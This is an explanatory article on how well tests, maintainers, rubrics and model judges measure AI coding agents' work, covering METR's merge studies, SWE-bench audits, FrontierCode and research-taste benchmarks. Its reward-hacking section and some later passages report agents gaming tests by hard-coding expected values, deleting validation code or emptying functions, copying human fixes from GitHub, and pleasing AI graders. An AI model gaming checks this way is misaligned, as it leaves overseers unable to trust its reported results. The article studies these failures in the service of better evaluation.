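The function lists the files in a folder, sorts them by name and returns the last one. The tests create `step_100`, `step_200` and `step_300`, then check that the function returns `step_300`. It does, so every test passes.

However, the function sorts the names alphabetically, which puts `step_900` after `step_1000`. If a job saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and crashes just after step 5,000, the function returns `step_900`, and the job repeats 4,100 steps of training. The codebase already had a function that lists checkpoints in numerical order, but the agent didn't look for it. The team now has two functions for one purpose, and fixing one won't fix the other. The agent also didn't document what file names the function requires. A careful reviewer could find all three problems in a few minutes, but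 a grader that runs only these tests would give the function full marks.

### METR's hand review in 2025

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared whether an AI agent's code passed tests with whether it could be merged. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken 20 minutes to four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. METR scored the agent's changes with the tests those developers had written, which the agent never saw. It then read 15 of the changes, each for a different issue, and judged whether the project could merge them without substantial extra work.

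The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. None of the 15 changes that METR read was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem | Changes that failed the tests | Changes that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Important parts have no adequate tests | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
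| Documentation is missing or below the project's standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or similar errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other poor quality, such as long-winded or fragile code | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Apart from the main function, the changes that passed the tests had roughly the same problems as those that failed. This is weak evidence because only four changes passed, but it suggests that the tests gave little information about the rest of the work.

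One of the passing changes was a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting any emoji. It behaved exactly like the human version, but the agent's code was longer, included unnecessary type checks, and didn't use an existing function for counting characters. METR thought a person could fix this change in 15 minutes. The average fix for the passing changes would take 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a whole task. So the agent had saved some work, although these are rough guesses by METR's staff, not the projects' developers.

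Another change shows that it isn't always clear who is at fault. The task was to write a function that runs some code on every item in a list. The agent's version also returned the list, while the human version returned nothing. The instructions didn't specify what the function should return, and no test checked it.

Both projects are large and have hundreds of contributors, so they have to be strict about documentation and formatting. METR points out that many projects are less strict. METR also used a basic scaffold, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old.

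### What maintainers would merge

METR did a larger version of the comparison in March 2026 for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which changes were written by AI.

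The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though all of them had already gone into the real project. They rated most of them as close to mergeable, so METR thinks the final decision is partly a matter of opinion. It measured the models against 68% rather than 100% for this reason. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' review than with the automatic grader. Some changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the issue, problems the tests had missed.

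Estimates of how long a task AI can handle depend heavily on whether its code is judged by tests or by maintainers. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on this benchmark was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that neither number is very stable, because the tasks don't vary much in length, but it is confident that the tests overstate the time horizon by a lot.

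The agents had only one try, whereas a human developer would normally get comments from the reviewer and revise the change. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, so it doesn't interpret the result as a limit on what the models can do. But METR also helped the agents by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests and by deleting stray debugging files before showing them the code.

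It's unclear whether the gap between scores from maintainers and scores from tests was growing or shrinking. Scores from maintainers rose more slowly, by about 10 percentage points a year, but the difference was much smaller and not statistically significant when METR counted only the models that were the best at their release. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which suggests that models were getting better at more than passing tests.

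Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in METR's study. *Are LLMs not getting better*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the objection that most people noticed a jump in quality with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which METR didn't test. Another objection is that "mergeable" is a vague standard. A programmer working alone might merge everything an agent writes and fix problems later, accepting worse code in return for speed. A lab could sensibly do the same with a one-off analysis script, but probably not with a tool that can kill training jobs.

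### Tests that fail correct code

Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark METR had used. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems.

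The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one issue was a request for a diagram-drawing tool to take account of type hints, the notes in Python code about what kind of data a function expects. The hidden tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. One human pull request fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the models covered only one.

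OpenAI audited 138 problems that a model had found difficult, so we can't apply the 59.4% flaw rate to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all the others were sound, a model given only the description would struggle to score much above 84%. So the best models may have been closer to the highest achievable score than 80.9% suggests.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task, and all three could reproduce some of the human fixes or the exact wording of some descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only its ID. A model that has seen a fix is also more likely to pass an unfair test, because it may remember the name the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered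 almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which version of the software introduced it.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, only 70% are sound, and a model that passes 80.3% must be passing broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

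Some of those broken tasks are too easy to pass. Engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI's agent-assisted review put the share at 4.1%. Labs also build many of their training tasks from old pull requests and the tests that came with them. Training on such tasks rewards unfinished work when the tests are too weak and discourages correct work when they are too strict.

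### Grading code as a reviewer would

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, tried to build a grader that applies a reviewer's standards. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version of the company's benchmark. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and spent more than 40 hours on each task. The grader runs hidden tests and adds several other checks:

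- It runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. A test that passes on broken code doesn't show that the fix works.
- It checks that the change is no larger than it needs to be and leaves unrelated files alone.
- If a correct solution uses different names from the ones in the tests, an AI model adjusts the tests to match. This deals with cases like `get_annotation`.
- An AI model compares the code with the maintainer's written standards for readability and design.

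Maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, which code must meet before it can be merged. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For multi-line warnings, it used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output was the same, so an ordinary test would have passed, but the maintainer had made this a blocker. If someone later changed where the new function sends its warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another.

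Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October, with larger changes and more emphasis on thoroughness. An agent has to meet unstated requirements that it could work out from the code. For instance, if the request describes a bug that also exists in a similar place, the agent should fix both. Most coding benchmarks don't require this. Cognition compares its tasks with one from Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose instructions list the features to leave out, the cases the hidden tests will cover and the exact speedup the agent needs to achieve.

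All eight models in Cognition's comparison did worse on the new version, and the top two lost the least:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
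| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

SWE-2 is Cognition's own model, so the company doesn't seem to have designed the new version to make itself look good. Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 more reinforcement learning. SWE-2 beats Kimi K3 by about 6 points on both versions, so the benefit of that training remained under the stricter grading.

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, according to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. This was the highest score in Anthropic's comparison. It isn't the share of changes that maintainers would merge, because a change that fails any blocker scores zero and one that clears them all scores up to 100%, depending on how many of the other criteria it meets. At least 49.1% of the changes must therefore have cleared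 every blocker. If those changes averaged 80%, about 61% of all changes cleared every blocker. Cognition chose difficult tasks for the benchmark, so the share would probably be higher for everyday work.

### Reward hacking

A model that trains against imperfect tests can learn to exploit them, because its reward depends only on whether an attempt passes. Suppose a model finds a real fix in 2% of its attempts at a difficult task. In another 10%, it uses a shortcut, such as making the function return the exact value the test checks for. Five of every six passing attempts are then shortcuts, and the training update reinforces each of them as strongly as a real fix. On an easy task, where the model finds a real fix in 80% of attempts, a shortcut used in 10% would account for only one pass in nine. This may help explain why Cursor saw more reward hacking as it made its training tasks harder.

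For example, the LinkedIn agent learned to delete validation code, and agents in the Bun port took a similar shortcut by emptying troublesome functions.

Hiding the tests helps, but agents can still find other shortcuts. METR looked for cheating in its August 2025 study and found that no agent had written code to fit particular tests, which would have been nearly impossible without seeing them. But the agents had internet access, and several times one found the human developer's solution on GitHub. METR excluded those attempts from its results. Labs can prevent this by cutting off internet access and, as the Kuaishou team did, deleting the project's later history.

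It is harder to tell how common reward hacking is. OpenAI's figures of 4.1% and 9.4% for weak tests in SWE-bench Pro give some idea of how often a model could pass with incomplete work, but they don't measure how often models do so, or whether by cheating or honest mistake. The LinkedIn result can't be generalised, since it comes from one small model and one check that was unusually easy to defeat.

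Better graders have fewer loopholes. Before Cognition accepts a FrontierCode task, the task's author must act as a lazy or hostile programmer and try to pass with a deliberately wrong solution. Devin also looks for loopholes. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's rate of accepting bad solutions is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Cognition made this measurement itself, but its way of searching for loopholes is sensible, and any lab could use it on its training tasks.

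At 40 hours per task, giving the same care to Alibaba's 807,693 training environments would take more than 32 million hours, or a year's work for about 16,000 people. Labs could do this for a small set of important tasks but would need AI to do most of the checking for the rest. In OpenAI's audit, the categories its agents assigned to broken tasks overlapped with the engineers' judgements in 74% of cases, which suggests that AI can already do some of this checking.

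### Has the quality caught up?

Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. Much of what METR's reviewers found missing falls under the second requirement. According to the company, many of its staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 but roughly as good by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed. Anthropic expected Claude's code to be better than human code within a year.

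These opinions have some advantages over METR's studies because they cover newer models and the kind of code that labs write, and they come from people who have to work with the result. But they are staff opinions about their employer's product. METR's maintainers judged specific changes without being told who had written them, whereas Anthropic has published no comparable test of its own code. Anthropic also reports that staff correct Claude less and less often. The code may be getting better, or staff may be reading less of it.

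The two sides may also be describing code written under different conditions. At Anthropic, an engineer has usually directed Claude's work and another Claude has checked the code for defects. METR's agents submitted their first attempt to a stranger. Greenblatt left agents to work on very large projects with little supervision in early 2026, and thought their code was low quality. Claude could well match human engineers when its work is supervised and reviewed, but still fall short of them when it isn't.

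Even AI code as good as human code will have bugs, because human code does. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes. While preparing FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition often found subtle problems in human solutions that projects had already merged, including a security hole that one of its agents discovered. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's final reference solution differs from the one the project merged.

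The Bun port is probably the best evidence that AI can write a large amount of code with very few bugs. It has 19 known regressions, or about one for every 28,000 lines of the original program. But the original program defined the correct behaviour in every case, and most new features have no such reference. FrontierCode 2.0 is closer to ordinary feature work, but the 49.1% score covers only the faults that maintainers thought to include in the criteria, so a bug that appears after three months on a live cluster wouldn't affect the score.

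A lab that writes much more code needs each line to be more reliable. If Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code had as many bugs per line as before, its engineers would be merging eight times as many bugs. To keep the number of new bugs constant, the code could have only an eighth as many per line, a much higher standard than matching human engineers.

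## Can training reach the work that no test checks?

FrontierCode's graders can apply many of a reviewer's standards, but only because maintainers wrote down beforehand what a good change looks like. Describing a good change in advance is often the hardest part of the later subtasks, which include understanding an unclear request, designing code that people can maintain, avoiding decisions that are hard to reverse, and choosing what to build.

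### What a grader would have to know

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to stop crashed jobs from wasting so much time. The agent could restart jobs sooner, save checkpoints more often or alert an engineer faster. Whoever writes a hidden test to grade the result has to decide which of these the researcher wanted and, to be fair, tell the agent. But then the request is no longer unclear, and the agent practises on an easier task. Erdil and colleagues give work on unclear requests as one example of what is hard to grade, because customers often don't have a full specification in mind.

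Maintainability is hard to grade because its effects appear later. As Pan, Liu and colleagues point out in *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a clean implementation and a hasty one can pass the same tests when they are new. The clean one is better only if it makes later changes easier, and when the code is graded, nobody knows which changes the team will want next year.

Erdil and colleagues also mention "trapdoor decisions", which are easy to make and hard to undo. For example, an agent writing the restart tool might pick a checkpoint format that works only with a fixed number of GPUs. Every test would pass, and the lab would discover the problem months later, when it tried to move a half-finished job to a smaller cluster. A grader would also have to notice that the agent had made a decision. In *Atlas* (2026), a study of how researchers make sense of long agent runs, agents made important choices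 about the direction of the research without pointing them out.

A lab's choice of project is hard to grade because the lab can't compare the result with what another project would have produced, and even a good choice can end badly if the team does the work poorly. Grading gets easier once someone has picked a number to improve, such as the share of time that GPUs spend on productive training. But people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, as frmsaul (2026) notes in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post about automating AI safety research.

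### Richer environments

Erdil and colleagues think that labs can reach this work with reinforcement learning if the environments become much more like a real job. Their company, Mechanize, builds such environments, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Their 2025 roadmap has three stages:

1. The lab trains a model on records of professionals doing the work, which gives reinforcement learning some successes to build on.
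2. The model practises in many varied environments that capture more of what engineers do.
3. The model works in the real world and learns from its own successes and failures, without a custom grader.

They expect the ability to learn on the job to emerge from the second stage, once the environments are good enough. In May 2025 they considered the existing environments rudimentary, and compared training in them to learning software engineering without internet access, important features of standard tools, or any way to work with more than two people at once.

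Cursor has since moved in this direction by training its models with the same tools its customers use. A lab could go further by having another model play a colleague. For the restart tool, this colleague might know that the lab has hardly any spare machines but mention it only when asked. Hidden tests that depend on this fact would reward agents for asking, so the lab could grade part of the work of understanding an unclear request. Somebody would still have to decide in advance what the colleague knows.

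OpenAI describes similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. When a request is ambiguous, the model fills in routine gaps, asks when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for the user on consequential decisions. Progress may not have been steady. In November, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make the new models "nice to work with".

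The evidence above is a company's description and a critic's impression. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Reward hacking is the known failure of training environments. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the AI security startup Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios and found cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Several other companies' models had rates above 10%. So some labs have made cheating fairly rare, at least in situations that someone thought to test.

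Labs also generally can't let a model use as many resources in training as it would on the job, as Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's article. A model can practise restarting small jobs thousands of times, but it can't practise managing thousands of three-month runs on 9,600 GPUs. He thinks skills learned on tasks that need fewer resources might transfer without much difficulty, which would make the limit less of an obstacle.

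### Rubrics scored by a model

A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good result. An expert writes the list, a model acting as judge decides which criteria the agent's work meets, and a program adds up the points. A rubric for the restart tool might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Never restarts a job that a person stopped on purpose | 4 |
| Uses the codebase's existing function for listing checkpoints | 3 |
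| Lets a new engineer change the time limit without reading the rest of the code | 2 |
| Documents which file names it expects | 1 |

A change that meets everything except the third criterion earns 8 of the 10 points, and the training program can use 0.8 as the reward just as it would a test result. FrontierCode's model-judged criteria work similarly, though they measure models rather than train them.

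Rubrics make it possible to train on work that has no tests, but the judge can still apply any criterion wrongly. In a 2026 experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, nine AI systems each worked on 15 open scientific problems, and GPT-6 Astra judged the resulting papers against strict criteria. Inc. Russia reports that human scientists agreed with the judge about the direction of the research every time, but about its scientific quality in only around two thirds of cases. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine systems, and 11 of its 15 papers passed without violations, the most of any system. It may have done the best work, so this doesn't prove favouritism. But a lab that trains a model against a similar judge risks the judge missing the same errors that the model does.

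Model judges also don't always follow the rubric. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to compare AI safety research proposals using the same rubric as human researchers. Under the rubric, they were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that they focused on this anyway 42% of the time. Reversing the order of the proposals also shifted the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

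A lab can correct for the order effect by running the judge twice, with the order swapped, and averaging the results. Other mistakes are harder to remove, and training reinforces whatever the judge rates highly, even when the rating is wrong. thezvi suspected a similar problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, which seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

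### Human preferences

A lab can also do without criteria and ask experts which of two results is better. It then trains a reward model, which gives each result a score *r*, to predict the experts' choices. A standard formula is:

P(experts prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that experts will choose A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning can then use the score as a reward. Labs have trained chatbots this way for years, and Amodei considers these subjective rewards part of the same recipe as the objective rewards used for mathematics and code.

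The method depends on experts agreeing, but they often disagree about research decisions. For TASTE, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of the others only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements that the researcher felt strongly confident about. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

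Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. Judging by the time allotted to each stage, the scoring and discussions took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour per remaining pair. The filtering also favours easy choices, whereas a lab needs taste most when two good options are close.

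A model can also learn the wrong thing from people's preferences. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' choices, the models often picked up simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. People's choices may also partly reflect what an agent told them. One participant in *Atlas* reported following the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it set out the options with reasons. A model trained on that participant's choices would mostly learn to agree with the earlier agent.

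### Later outcomes

Instead of asking for opinions, a lab could wait, say, six months and reward a change if the code is still in use and has needed few fixes. However, by then the lab may have replaced the model that wrote it. Survival is also an ambiguous sign of quality, because bad code sometimes stays in use when nobody dares to change it.

Pan and colleagues found a way to shorten the wait by using records of work that agents had already done. When an agent attempts a task several times, two attempts may start the same way and then diverge, with only one succeeding. An agent may also abandon one direction during a single attempt and succeed with another. In both cases, the researchers cut the record off just before the choice, asked a model which direction to take, and counted the direction that had succeeded as the correct answer.

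This produced 502 questions, 390 from engineering and 112 from AI research. Two people checked the answers to 100 of the questions after seeing how each attempt had turned out. When they had a clear preference, it matched the recorded answer in 170 of 172 cases. A model has to answer correctly with the options in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. The best of 14 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%.

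The researchers then used the engineering questions for training. They told one copy of a small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, which direction had worked, and it wrote out its reasoning. They trained a second copy to reason the same way without being told the answer. On tasks it hadn't seen, the second copy's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. Another agent then attempted 41 engineering tasks with the trained model's advice. It succeeded 33.7% of the time, compared with 14.6% without advice and 39.0% when the advice was always right.

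This is good evidence that labs can train engineering judgement without expert labels. But the advice covered decisions that the researchers had already found in earlier attempts at the same 41 tasks. The trained model only had to choose between two options, whereas an engineer also has to notice that a decision matters and think of the options.

The method also works less well where it would be most useful. Across the 14 models, average accuracy was 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible, but 21.0% when the evidence appeared after further work. Giving two of the models more time to reason made almost no difference. Even the later evidence appeared within a single agent's attempt at a task, while the consequences of choosing a project or a checkpoint format can take months to appear.

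### The dispute over generalisation

Labs wouldn't need to grade every kind of judgement if skill at checkable tasks carried over to the rest. Amodei told Patel that it does. He based his argument on the history of pretraining:

1. Models trained on a narrow range of text generalise badly. As Amodei recalls, OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from fiction, and getting better at fiction did little for other kinds of text.
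2. Models began to generalise when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from across the web. Given a list of house sizes and prices, a model could roughly predict the next price, although it had never seen that exact task.
3. Reinforcement learning improves with scale in the same way. Scores rise steadily with more training on a wide variety of tasks.
4. Labs are now broadening reinforcement learning as they once broadened pretraining, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks.
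5. Broader training should therefore produce broader abilities, and Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks it can verify to tasks it can't.

The comparison is weakest at the fourth step. Every text has a next word to predict, so OpenAI could train on essays and design discussions as easily as on anything else. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and the easiest tasks to add are those that already have a reliable one. So a lab could add thousands of environments and still have very few that teach a model to choose a project, whereas GPT-2's training data included examples of most kinds of writing. The argument therefore depends heavily on what Anthropic says it has already seen.

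Patel objected that people improve even without verifiable rewards, so Amodei's emphasis on verification suggests he doubts that models generalise the way people do. Amodei replied that it was a matter of degree. In his pessimistic scenario, AI learns all the verifiable tasks and many of the others, but not all of them. This answers Patel's objection, but it leaves open that AI could do nearly all of the engineering loop and still need people to choose what to build.

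Patel also asked why labs need so many custom environments. Paraphrasing the computer scientist Rich Sutton, he said that something with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and special environments to learn Excel, which suggests that models lack this core. Amodei answered that the environments aren't meant to cover every skill, just as pretraining doesn't cover every possible sentence. He accepted that models need far more data than people do and called this a genuine puzzle, but guessed that it probably doesn't matter, since trained models are already very good at learning from their context, the text they can see while working. Patel then asked why anyone would build environments to teach a model to use Slack if it could learn that while working, and Amodei said he could speak only for Anthropic.

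Erdil and colleagues accept much of the criticism. In 2025 they wrote that reinforcement learning produced models that were good at narrow tasks but generalised poorly, and that AI learned much less efficiently than the human brain. But they attributed the poor generalisation to a shortage of good environments, not a flaw in the learning method. Whether they are right may not matter for engineering tools, because a lab can build an environment for every tool its engineers use. It's much harder to see how a lab would build enough environments to train models to choose between projects.

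Greenblatt's experience in early 2026 fits Amodei's view less well. He thought AI models had quite bad taste in many domains, and that their taste was improving substantially more slowly than their general skill as agents and didn't transfer well between domains. He tentatively suggests that taste comes mostly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same domain, and that pretraining may be progressing two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If so, training on code would improve taste in code but do little for taste in research. Even in software, where labs have done so much training, he often found that taste was the main bottleneck on less well-specified tasks.

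Anthropic suggests that AI could eventually acquire research taste, just as it learned to explain why a joke is funny. Greenblatt thought that fast pretraining progress in 2026 might improve taste quickly.

### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic tested how well Claude judges what to do next in research. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher took a detour while working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, won 64%.

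The selection of cases strongly favoured the models. Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so a reasonable alternative had a good chance of winning. As a check, it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The two results give a rough idea of how a model would do on ordinary decisions. If a fraction *d* of a researcher's decisions are detours, the model wins 0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*) of the time. It wins more than half the time only if more than about 68% of the decisions are detours, and few researchers are wrong that often. The calculation may slightly understate the model's ability, because a suggestion that is as good as a strong human decision doesn't count as a win.

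The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same cases. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the true improvement could be much smaller than 13 points. It is still some evidence for Amodei's view, because nobody can write a test for the best next step in an investigation.

### Choosing before and after the results

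TASTE provides better evidence for Greenblatt's view. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. It was the only one of 19 models to do clearly better than chance, and it barely met that standard. If all 19 had guessed independently, we would expect the luckiest to score about 60% too. But Fable 5 scored only 48% when it did less reasoning, which suggests its result wasn't pure luck.

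Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Much of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers may therefore come from the models judging how well a proposal answers its question, contrary to the rubric's instructions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither side enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers who had six months to four years of experience in AI safety, not whether the proposals would have worked.

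Being a strong agent didn't seem to help much with judging research. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general agent benchmarks. With so few pairs, any score between about 40% and 60% is consistent with guessing, so TASTE can't rank the models reliably. But if agent skill carried over strongly, these two should have stood out.

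*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found a very different result on eight AI R&D tasks, such as selecting data for pretraining. The model under test designed experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. The model could change its plan after each report. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to do the same, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the GPU time to reach the same score. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months.

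Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that were easy to verify and gave quick feedback, and they supplied the problem to solve. In TASTE, a model gets no feedback and has to choose between two proposals before anyone has tried either. So the two results are compatible. AI can now choose the next experiment better than experts when results arrive quickly, but it is still poor at choosing a direction before there are any results. This also fits the sharp drop in accuracy that Pan and colleagues found when the evidence came later.

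Their data also show that judgement only partly follows general skill. Across 11 models, scores on their questions had a correlation of 0.63 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, so differences in coding ability accounted for about 39% of the variation in judgement. For the engineering questions alone, the correlation was only 0.37. Some skill probably carries over, but a model that is excellent at finishing tasks can still be mediocre at choosing between approaches.

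Choosing what to work on seems to be harder still. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models often picked the same topics and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. When experts rated proposals without knowing which came from AI, the AI ones fell furthest behind the human ones on chances of success. AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared got the lowest ratings, which suggests these were weaker ideas rather than opportunities people had missed.

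Anthropic found a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, the leader in its comparison on FrontierCode 2.0. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's report of "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in a biology trial, including a tendency to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Greenblatt's view would predict this for a model with much more training in code than in biology research.

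These results suggest that labs can train the kind of design judgement the restart tool required long before they can train a model to choose projects. A lab could record a month of failures, run a hundred versions of the tool against them, and reward the design choices that saved the most GPU time. The lab could not grade the decision to build the tool in the same way without knowing what its engineers would have achieved if they had spent the time on something else.

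## What still slows the loop when AI writes the code?

If an agent writes the restart tool in an hour instead of a week, the whole project gets much faster only if writing the code was most of the work. Somebody still has to decide that the tool is worth building, a colleague may take two days to start reviewing it, and a trial on the live cluster takes as long as before. As labs hand over more subtasks to agents, the remaining ones take up a growing share of the time.

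### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists have a formula for this, called Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the speedup of the whole is:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The denominator is the time the work takes now as a fraction of the time it took before. Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code, and AI makes that part 10 times faster. The coding now takes 0.05 of a week and the other work still takes 0.5, so the whole job runs 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8 times faster. Even if the code appeared instantly, the job would run only 2 times faster. If AI makes 80% of the work 10 times faster, the whole job runs about 3.6 times faster.

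| Share of the work accelerated | Whole job if that share is 10 times faster | If it is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If AI speeds up only half the job, making the coding even faster soon stops helping. Automating the last few percent of the work helps a great deal, but those are the subtasks that labs find hardest to train models to do.

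Anthropic uses Amdahl's law to describe its experience. As the company began to produce more code, human review became a new bottleneck. Employees working with Claude also came up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company could pursue. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to limit future progress.

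### When the mix of work changes

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. In practice, they do more of whatever has become cheap. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests, which take five. AI then cuts a pull request to one hour. If the engineer keeps dividing the day equally, the daily output goes from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests to 4 of each. METR measures the gain in three ways:

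- **Old tasks:** The old day's work took 8 hours and now takes 4.8, so the engineer is 1.67 times as fast. This is the figure Amdahl's law gives.
- **New tasks:** The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the engineer is 3 times as fast.
- **Value:** If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it is 2.24 times as high as before.

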